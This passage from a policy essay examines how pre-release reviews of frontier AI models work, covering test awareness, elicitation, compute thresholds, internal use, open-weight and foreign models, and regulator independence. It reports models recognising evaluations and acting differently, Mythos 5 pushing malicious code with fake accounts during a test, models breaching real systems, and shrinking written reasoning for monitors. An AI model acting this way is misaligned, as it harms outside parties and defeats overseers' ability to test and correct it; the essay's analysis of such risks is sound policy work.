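A full judgement of danger combines many results like these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to support its conclusion about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. A conclusion that depends on several claims can be much less certain than any one of them. If it depended on five independent claims, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 per cent. That calculation does not apply directly to Anthropic's claims, because they overlap and some describe backup protections in case others fail. A gatekeeper would therefore have to assess the whole argument, which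 takes a different skill from running a test.

Developers often defend a release by arguing that a model is not capable enough to be very dangerous. This requires tests that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that developers are running short of such tests. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the score no longer shows how much more it could do. The post suggests using problems that nobody has solved, such as those in one part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Those problems would again show some of a model's limits, though a model could fail at unsolved mathematics and still be very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, complained more broadly in a call for research proposals that governments and companies had tied commitments to capability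 evaluations that were not on track to support them.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in all those runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic's audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice.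 Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema's objection is that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how those choices changed. If the model only added a remark that the situation looked artificial, the audit is still useful. If it held back from sabotage that it would otherwise have attempted, the audit is close to worthless.

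A model may also behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No third party was harmed.

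In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation may therefore be partly a rationalisation. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

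Bad conduct in a test is thus a good reason to worry, but good conduct is weak reassurance if the model suspected it was being tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's exercise, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An official deciding whether to allow a release would badly want to know which explanation is right. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, reports interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence at all.

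### Effort, access and 30 days

A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators try to get the best performance out of it, for example by improving its instructions or giving it better tools. This work is called elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted how well agents would do by early 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The forecast was that they would solve 54 per cent of tasks with little elicitation and 87 per cent with the best available methods. These were only forecasts, but a gap of that size could put the same model on either side of a legal threshold.

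Evaluators' access affects the result in a similar way. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, suggested that AISI had received only shallow access to that model, and warned that users with more time and newer techniques might find abilities the evaluators had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Evaluators now often get versions with reduced safeguards, so this problem has shrunk, but the public still has longer to experiment than any evaluator.

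Rare faults require many runs. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a test of ten runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem. For a fault that occurs on average once in 43 runs, the chance would be only 21 per cent, and even a test of 43 runs would miss it more than a third of the time.

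An evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. A popular model may handle millions of conversations a day, so even much rarer faults would still appear in use. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the evidence on test awareness gives some reason to doubt that they do.

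Reviewing test results also takes time. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this batch contained a fourth incident, from January. By then, the evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

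Hassabis's proposal and the June executive order allow up to 30 days for a review, but nobody appears to have published a study of what evaluators can establish in that time. The evidence above suggests that a month is enough to run automated hacking tests thousands of times, attack the safeguards, and perhaps hold a short exercise with human participants if the evaluators have recruited them in advance. A month is probably too short to rule out rare misconduct or predict what users will discover with new techniques. Evaluators have even less time if the developer spends two weeks repairing a fault and they then have to test the repaired model.

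Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act when an independent evaluator had too little time or access, but it sets no minimum for either. It may be better to start evaluations earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. An evaluator who had followed a model through training could spend the last 30 days testing the finished safeguards instead of learning how the model works.

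### What errors do to a refusal

In a hypothetical example, a regulator tests 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous, and blocks every model that the test flags. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 95. The table compares this test with one that catches only 40 per cent of the dangerous models, perhaps because some of them recognise that they are being tested and behave well.

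| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 4 | 2 |
| Dangerous models released | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless models refused | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Chance that a refused model is dangerous | 30% | 17% |
| Chance that a released model is dangerous | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Even with the better test, most refusals are mistakes, because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. A developer whose model failed could truthfully tell a court that the model was probably safe. If the law required the regulator to prove that a model was more likely than not dangerous, a failed test alone would not be enough at either detection rate.

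Those mistakes may still be worth making. Let L be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing every model flagged by the better test prevents 4L of harm but causes 9.5C of losses, so it is worthwhile if L is more than about 2.4 times C. With the weaker test, L has to be nearly five times C. If the danger is an epidemic or a power grid failure, L could be hundreds of times C, which would easily meet both conditions.

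Using the weaker test reduces the value of a pass more than the value of a fail. Before any testing, each model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. That chance falls to 1.2 per cent for a model that passes the better test, but only to 3.4 per cent for one that passes the weaker test. A regulator that announced a pass on the weaker test as proof of safety might make things worse, because hospitals and software companies could relax their own precautions. Opponents of blocking often cite poor detection as an argument against refusals, but it is a stronger argument against trusting approvals.

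Nobody knows how often tests misjudge frontier models. A regulator that refuses a harmless model may never learn of the mistake, and a dangerous model may be on sale for a year before anyone misuses it. Five developers might produce about twenty covered releases a year, so testing 100 models would take five years, and the tests would have changed by then. Developers can learn something by deliberately training flawed models and checking whether testers catch them, though planted flaws may be easier to find than unintended ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes experience with adversarially designed training among its evidence.

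### Which models to test

A gatekeeper also needs a rule for choosing which models to test. The main American proposals use four different ones.

| Rule | When the developer can know | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 training operations, plus a revenue or spending test (Anthropic) | Before training | Dangerous models from companies below the financial limits |
| More than 10^26 training operations (July FRONTIER Act) | Before training | Capable models that took less computing |
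| Benchmark scores (Hassabis) | After training | Dangers that the chosen benchmarks do not measure |
| Classified hacking test (executive order) | After the government tests the model | Biological weapons and other dangers unrelated to hacking |

Legislators like computing thresholds because a developer can calculate whether it will cross one before it spends money on training. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier model by the 10^26 figure, and the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the total includes any later "substantial modification". California's law, in the copy held by CounselStack, also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by moving computing from initial training to a later stage.

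Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's remark that many had used "considerably less" and reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26. If so, a rule set at that threshold would have covered the models that frightened the government in June but left out much of the rest of Anthropic's range.

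Even so, Kaplan's disclosure is a serious problem for the 10^26 rule. The threshold was supposed to identify models at the frontier, but a leading developer has now advanced the frontier with a model that falls below it. Kaplan adds that public estimates of training computation have typically been too high, so an outsider may wrongly think a model is covered. Only the developer knows for certain, so a regulator would need the right to inspect training records.

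Anthropic's lower figure leaves more room for gains in efficiency, but continued gains would eventually make it too high as well. The company's framework allows for this by having an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. Computing power has become a poor way to tell which finished models are dangerous, though Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

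A benchmark score measures ability more directly, but the threshold needs constant updating. Understanding AI reports that the best model in 2020 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the test's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A legal threshold based on MMLU would by now treat almost every capable model alike. Hassabis would revise the benchmarks regularly, which helps, but a developer could still try to avoid review by making little effort to draw out its model's abilities during testing and reporting a low score.

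The executive order's hacking test comes closest to measuring a danger itself, and its secrecy makes it hard to train a model to pass.

Lowering a threshold can cause more harmless models to be wrongly flagged. If a wider rule added 400 harmless models to the invented example, a test with the same error rate would wrongly flag 40 of them and catch no more dangerous ones. A sensible arrangement would use computing or spending to decide which developers must run a cheap standard test, under supervision, and then use the results to choose models for the full review. The EU's AI Act already partly combines the two approaches, since the Commission can designate models below the act's computing threshold.

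### Decisions short of refusal

A gatekeeper rarely has to choose between banning a model and ignoring a bad result. Weak evidence can justify a minor precaution, and the gatekeeper can wait for strong evidence before refusing release. This is the best reply to a sceptic who might conclude from all this that tests are too unreliable to keep a product off the market.

The easiest response to a worrying result is often to ask for more evidence. In the example with 80 per cent detection, the first test flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. If a second test had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 3.2 of those 4 dangerous models and about 1 of the 9.5 harmless ones. A model that failed both tests would have a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 30 per cent after one failure. With 40 per cent detection, two failures would bring the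 chance to only 46 per cent. The second test has to use a different method, because a model that recognises one honeypot will probably recognise another built in the same way. A trial with human novices, or an examination of the model's internal computations, would add more than another batch of similar questions.

Staged release lets a gatekeeper learn from real use while limiting the harm if a test's warning was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks with approved companies before its public launch. A developer delayed that long by a false alarm would lose some sales but could still sell the product. Early customers may also show how a model behaves in situations that nobody designed as a test. But a small group of customers will not try everything that a determined criminal would, and a hostile organisation may get into the group.

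A gatekeeper can also attach conditions to a release, preferably measurable ones. For example, it might allow the release once a team of a stated size has failed to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, or require the developer to withhold certain tools from the model until a further test. The conditions should last as long as the danger does. Anthropic's framework would require a new system card when a developer releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability, which would give outsiders a chance to notice the change.

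Conditions that depend on monitoring are becoming less reliable. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In its sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. But models are getting better at working without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

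Blocking a model makes most sense when evaluators have seen it do something dangerous, rather than when they have only a borderline score. If a model repeatedly breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, its safeguards fail within minutes, and the developer cannot repair them, the regulator has little left to infer. It should still check whether older models can do the same, because if they can, blocking the new one would achieve little. A failed test of conduct could also justify blocking a model, but the regulator would want to see the behaviour more than once and in more than one setting.

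A law that only let officials approve or refuse a model would therefore waste much of the information tests can provide. Officials should also be able to delay a release for a fixed period while they gather specific evidence, or limit who may use the model. These options work best when the developer hosts the model and can change the terms later. A developer that plans to publish the weights could offer hosted access first, but publishing them can't be undone, so that decision has to be based on the test results available at the time.

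## Whether control at release reaches the models that matter

A release review takes place shortly before a developer starts selling a model. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for months. The review binds only developers that the reviewing government can give orders to, and it covers only the version that the testers saw.

### Use inside the company

AI developers use each new model to help build the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much difference this makes. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on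 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old pace.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

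According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. The share in March was 23 per cent. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

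A regulator who saw models only at launch could miss much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still put the change down to a single jump at Mythos, and that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.)

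An unreleased model can also do damage directly. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal hacking tests, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discloses that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A ban on selling those models would not have prevented the attack.

Theft is also a danger, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters on the developer's servers. California's law treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A company that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt might therefore not have to report it as such an incident.

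### Reports, earlier checkpoints and a waiting period

The mildest fix is to require companies to report on internal use. California already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. This puts little burden on developers, but they write the summaries themselves and the public cannot request copies.

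How a company words such a report can matter a great deal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

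METR has twice disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of this risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that sampled too few people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after that review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Mandatory reports would be much more useful if a regulator received the full version and had someone qualified to dispute it.

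A stricter fix would move the review earlier. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a lab starts to develop a new model or deploys one internally, with a federal agency or a licensed auditor checking the work. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks on the labs to test how well they protect their weights, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes adding a checkpoint during training, which would require structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that airlines and nuclear plants rely on, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

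An assessment at the start of training can only be a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. Assessors can still check whether the company has secured its weights and decided what would make it stop. Once a working version exists, the main difficulty is that development has no single moment like a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in a sandbox during research and then monitoring them closely once staff use them. But a lab may move dozens of versions between these stages, and requiring outside approval each time would stop ordinary engineering. It seems more workable to require permission to begin wide internal use and then monitor continuously.

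Such a scheme might not need many staff. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. At that rate, roughly a dozen could study five companies continuously, although people who can do this work are scarce. Access is harder to secure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Midway through the study, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A statute could guarantee access for government examiners, but they would then hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets and become targets for spies themselves.

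Amodei has also proposed a compulsory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Such a wait would delay research by much less than its length, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old model lets researchers work 1.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one 2 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the lab would lose the equivalent of 14 × (2.0 − 1.8) = 2.8 days of unassisted research, and in a 90-day wait it would lose 18. The wait would slow research more if the new model were a larger improvement, which is also when a lab would most want time to examine it first.

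The waiting period would be hard to define and police. A lab may use the same model to repair a training tool that its safety and capabilities teams share, and it could call the work safety research. The 14-day version is also short for testing, because ruling out rare misconduct takes many runs. Only the lab's own records would show whether it had waited, so the rule would need inspectors with access to them.

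### Models that anyone can download

An order to withdraw an open-weight model would end official downloads, but people who already had copies could still retrain them to weaken the safeguards and share the result.

Blocking the release of a closed model works only until somebody publishes an open model with similar abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

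Raschka's estimate uses the firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores for general ability, while Epoch AI's covers only hacking. A model can do well across a broad range of tests and still be mediocre at hacking. The estimates are also seven weeks apart, and one strong open release can shorten the gap immediately. When a benchmark has become too easy, a lag in months can also make the models appear closer than they are.

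Epoch AI's figure is more useful for a decision about a hacking model. If a regulator blocked the release of such a model in December and the lag stayed the same, it could expect an open model with comparable abilities around June or July. Neither estimate covers biological weapons, so a regulator worried about those would need a separate measurement. Raschka's baseline leaves out models that labs have not released, so open models are probably more than three months behind the best systems inside the labs.

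The obvious fix is to test open-weight models before publication, assuming users will remove their safeguards. Testers would retrain the model to follow harmful requests and measure what it could then do. This is a stricter standard than closed models face, and some models that would be safe enough behind a company's filters would fail it. Legitimate users would lose access to those models, including hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers and researchers who need to study a model's internals.

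A gatekeeper would also have to check what people can already download. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, about six months behind the closed leaders, and so about three months behind Kimi. Judging by general ability, blocking Ergo would mostly send its users to a Chinese competitor. But if a regulator approved anything no more dangerous than an existing download, the least cautious developer in the world would set the standard for everybody. A regulator could reasonably approve Ergo today because Kimi is already available, and still refuse an American open model that was clearly better than Kimi at hacking.

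### Models from abroad

A US body could not force a foreign company to have a model tested before publishing it on a foreign website. Chinese law is little help, because its filing rules mostly do not apply to downloadable weights. American authorities do have some power over how a foreign model reaches US customers.

| How an American gets the model | What the US could do | Who could still use it |
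|---|---|---|
| Through the foreign developer's app or servers | Forbid the company to offer the service in the US | People who disguise their location |
| From an American cloud company that hosts the weights | Let hosts offer only tested versions | Customers of hosts abroad |
| By downloading the weights and running them | Bar contractors and certain industries from using them | Everyone else, including criminals |

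A ban on a foreign service has a precedent. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating existing copies. The rules it used cover technology from listed foreign adversaries, including China, so they might support an order against a Chinese chatbot but not a French one. A ban on downloading weights would be harder both to enforce and to defend in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights.

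Many American companies already depend on Chinese models. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The report found that start-ups and large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call this reliance a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

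A purchasing ban would protect a power company from a model with a hidden flaw, unless the company had already built the model into its systems. It would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the company. American firms would also pay more for software, and some would get a worse product. A ban based on nationality might exclude a safe Chinese model while still allowing models from a careless developer elsewhere. CAISI already evaluates some Chinese models, so Congress could at least tie the ban to test results, though a test might miss a deliberately hidden flaw.

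Amodei would rather slow foreign developers earlier, by controlling the chips they need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports, including the Chip Security Act, which as first introduced would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Chip controls may limit how many frontier models a country can train, but they take years to work and cost American chipmakers sales. They are also less effective if developers keep learning to train strong models with less computing power.

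Diplomacy could help in a narrower way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has agreed on with China. An American official could use it to warn Beijing that a Chinese open model had helped attackers, and Chinese officials have ways to pressure the developer. They would probably be more willing to use them if the model also threatened networks in China.

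### Changes after approval

A model on sale may differ from the one that evaluators tested months earlier. The developer may have trained it further or loosened a filter that annoyed customers. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June shutdown also blocks some harmless coding work, so the company has a commercial reason to relax it.

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Internet access, a longer memory or permission to run programs lets it finish tasks it could previously only describe. Running many copies at once has a similar effect. Customers add many of these features themselves, and the developer may not know what they have built. Evaluators should therefore test a model with better tools than it will have at launch, though they cannot anticipate every product built with it.

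The usual fix is a trigger for a new evaluation, such as the thresholds in OpenAI's June blueprint. The wording of the trigger matters because developers can divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a rule required a new review whenever a version scored 10 per cent higher on a hacking test than the version before it. Five updates that each raised the score by 8 per cent would together raise it by 47 per cent without triggering a review. The increase should be measured from the last version that evaluators examined.

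Requiring permission for every update can also do harm, because attackers could exploit a broken safeguard while the developer waited for approval to repair it. A sensible rule would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards, but require review before they weakened a safeguard or gave the model a major new tool. Some repairs would still be hard to classify, because a change that blocks one kind of misuse may make another easier.

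To reduce paperwork, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical software describe planned updates, and how they will test them, in their original application. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without applying again. An AI gatekeeper could do the same for routine retraining. The arrangement would cover fewer changes to frontier models than to medical software, because developers of frontier models often discover new abilities only after training. But a developer can fairly easily undo a bad update to a hosted model by going back to the last approved version while evaluators examine the new one.

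### What a few months are worth

If open or foreign models will catch up, refusing a release mostly delays the spread of the model's capabilities. OpenAI argues that the present is a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give people who protect computer systems an advantage. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June wanted a delay of a few weeks for a similar reason.

Delaying a model's release does little good unless defenders can use the model in the meantime. If nobody outside the lab has access, a hospital's security staff learn nothing new about the flaws in their systems, and those flaws will still be there when an equivalent open model arrives. Defenders also need enough people to install the repairs. Six months may be plenty for a large cloud company, but a rural hospital with old equipment might still be exposed after two years.

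Defenders have fewer options against some dangers. No software update protects people from a new pathogen, and developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than the lag between closed and open models. A few months might still let companies that sell synthetic DNA tighten their checks on customers. For the risk of losing control of AI, the time would go to research on how to control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this argument for slowing capability improvements, so that efforts to prevent risks can keep up. In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

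Opponents reply that a delay burdens only the companies that obey. An American developer would lose sales while a foreign one sold to the same customers, and criminals would use whatever they could download. By Raschka's figure, routinely holding every American frontier model for a 30-day review would give up about a third of the public lead over the best open model, and a 90-day review would give up all of it. The delays might also slow open models somewhat, because developers often train models on the outputs of stronger ones already on sale, but nobody has measured by how much. If the House chairs are right that Chinese models are hard to remove, customers who switched to one might stay with it.

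This is a good argument against delaying every model, but it is weaker when evaluators find that one model can do something dangerous that no available model can. Criminals and foreign companies cannot supply that ability yet, so for a while the restriction keeps it from attackers too. The developer could still sell its older models and charge vetted defenders for early use of the new one.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei believes the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a short hold on a few models. Amodei's version of a 60-to-90-day rule would apply to research use and might delay progress by much less than its length suggests, though such a rule looks alarming next to a three-month lag. Each day of a hold on public sales shortens the commercial lead by a day.

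A regulator that blocks a model's release because of its hacking ability should check regularly whether any open model has the same ability. Once one does, continuing to block the release would mainly hurt the company that complied, and defenders without early access would have a stronger claim to the better tool.

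## Whether a gatekeeper can stay independent of the firms it judges

Anyone who decides how long to hold back a model also has something to gain or lose from the decision. Let p be the probability that releasing a model now leads to serious harm that a delay would have prevented. Let H be the size of that harm and C the full cost of the delay, including what customers lose by waiting. Holding the model is worthwhile when

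p × H > C,

or in other words when p is greater than C/H. If a delay costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 1,000.

Few decision-makers bear the whole of either cost. One that bears a share c of the cost of delay and a share h of the harm will hold the model only when

p > (c/h) × (C/H).

A gatekeeper sets the right threshold for release if it bears equal shares of the cost of delay and of the harm from a disaster, even if both shares are small. Suppose the right threshold is a 0.1 per cent probability of disaster. A developer might bear 60 per cent of the cost of delay, through lost sales, but only 2 per cent of the harm, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay. Its threshold would then be 30 times too high, and it would release a model unless the probability of disaster exceeded 3 per cent. Officials at a public regulator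 face blame and damaged careers instead. If they feel 5 per cent of the cost of delay and 50 per cent of the harm, they will hold back any model with a probability of disaster above 0.01 per cent. These shares are invented, but it is plausible that developers release too much and regulators hold back too much.

An industry body that answers to several rival companies would probably be lenient toward its members and strict toward outsiders. Members could gain customers by delaying a rival's model, but the same few companies would judge each other's models many times a year, and one that blocks a rival can expect the same treatment later. Outsiders can't retaliate. Fear of legislation gives members a reason to be stricter with each other, because a disaster at one lab could bring harsh laws for all of them. That fear is strongest for accidents the public would notice and blame on AI.

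Four existing institutions offer a rough test of these predictions.

| | Who pays? | Who does the checking? | Who can stop the firm or product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Member firms | FINRA staff | FINRA, with review by the SEC |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), work delegated to Boeing | Boeing pays the checkers; public funds pay the FAA | Boeing employees | The FAA |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Nuclear operators | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
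| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), new drugs | Drug companies and taxpayers | FDA staff | The FDA |

### FINRA and its members

FINRA, which gets its legal authority from Congress and the SEC, oversees about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 people. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives operating revenue of $1.66 billion, most of it from fees on members. FINRA had enough left over to return $150 million to them. That year it barred 187 people and suspended 235, but it suspended four firms and expelled one. Most firms presumably did nothing to deserve expulsion, so these numbers alone don't establish that FINRA is lenient with its members.

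FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 per cent fewer than the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). This trend is just as hard to interpret, because members may be behaving better or FINRA may be trying less hard. FINRA says in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* that its operating budget assumes no income from fines and that staff pay does not depend on them, so it at least has no financial reason to punish the innocent.

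An older scandal is better evidence that members go easy on each other. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept a wide gap between the prices at which the dealers bought and sold, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was supposed to police the dealers. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD and that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules. The NASD accepted a board on which members of the industry were a minority, and agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

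FINRA now wants to undo part of that settlement. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority on its board. An AI body could start with the independent majority that Hassabis wants and lose it once the public stops paying attention, unless a statute fixes the board's composition.

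FINRA has critics on both the right and the left. In 2025, the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing such bodies, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* that they can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The comparison between FINRA and an AI gatekeeper is weak in two respects. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can offend any one of them without endangering its budget, whereas a body with five equal funders could lose a fifth of its income if one left. FINRA can also often find misconduct in trading records after it happens, but an AI gatekeeper would have to judge a danger before it harmed anyone.

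### The FAA and Boeing

Congress lets the FAA delegate some of its certification work to employees of the companies it regulates. The agency could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA once appointed these employees individually, but under a scheme that took full effect in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

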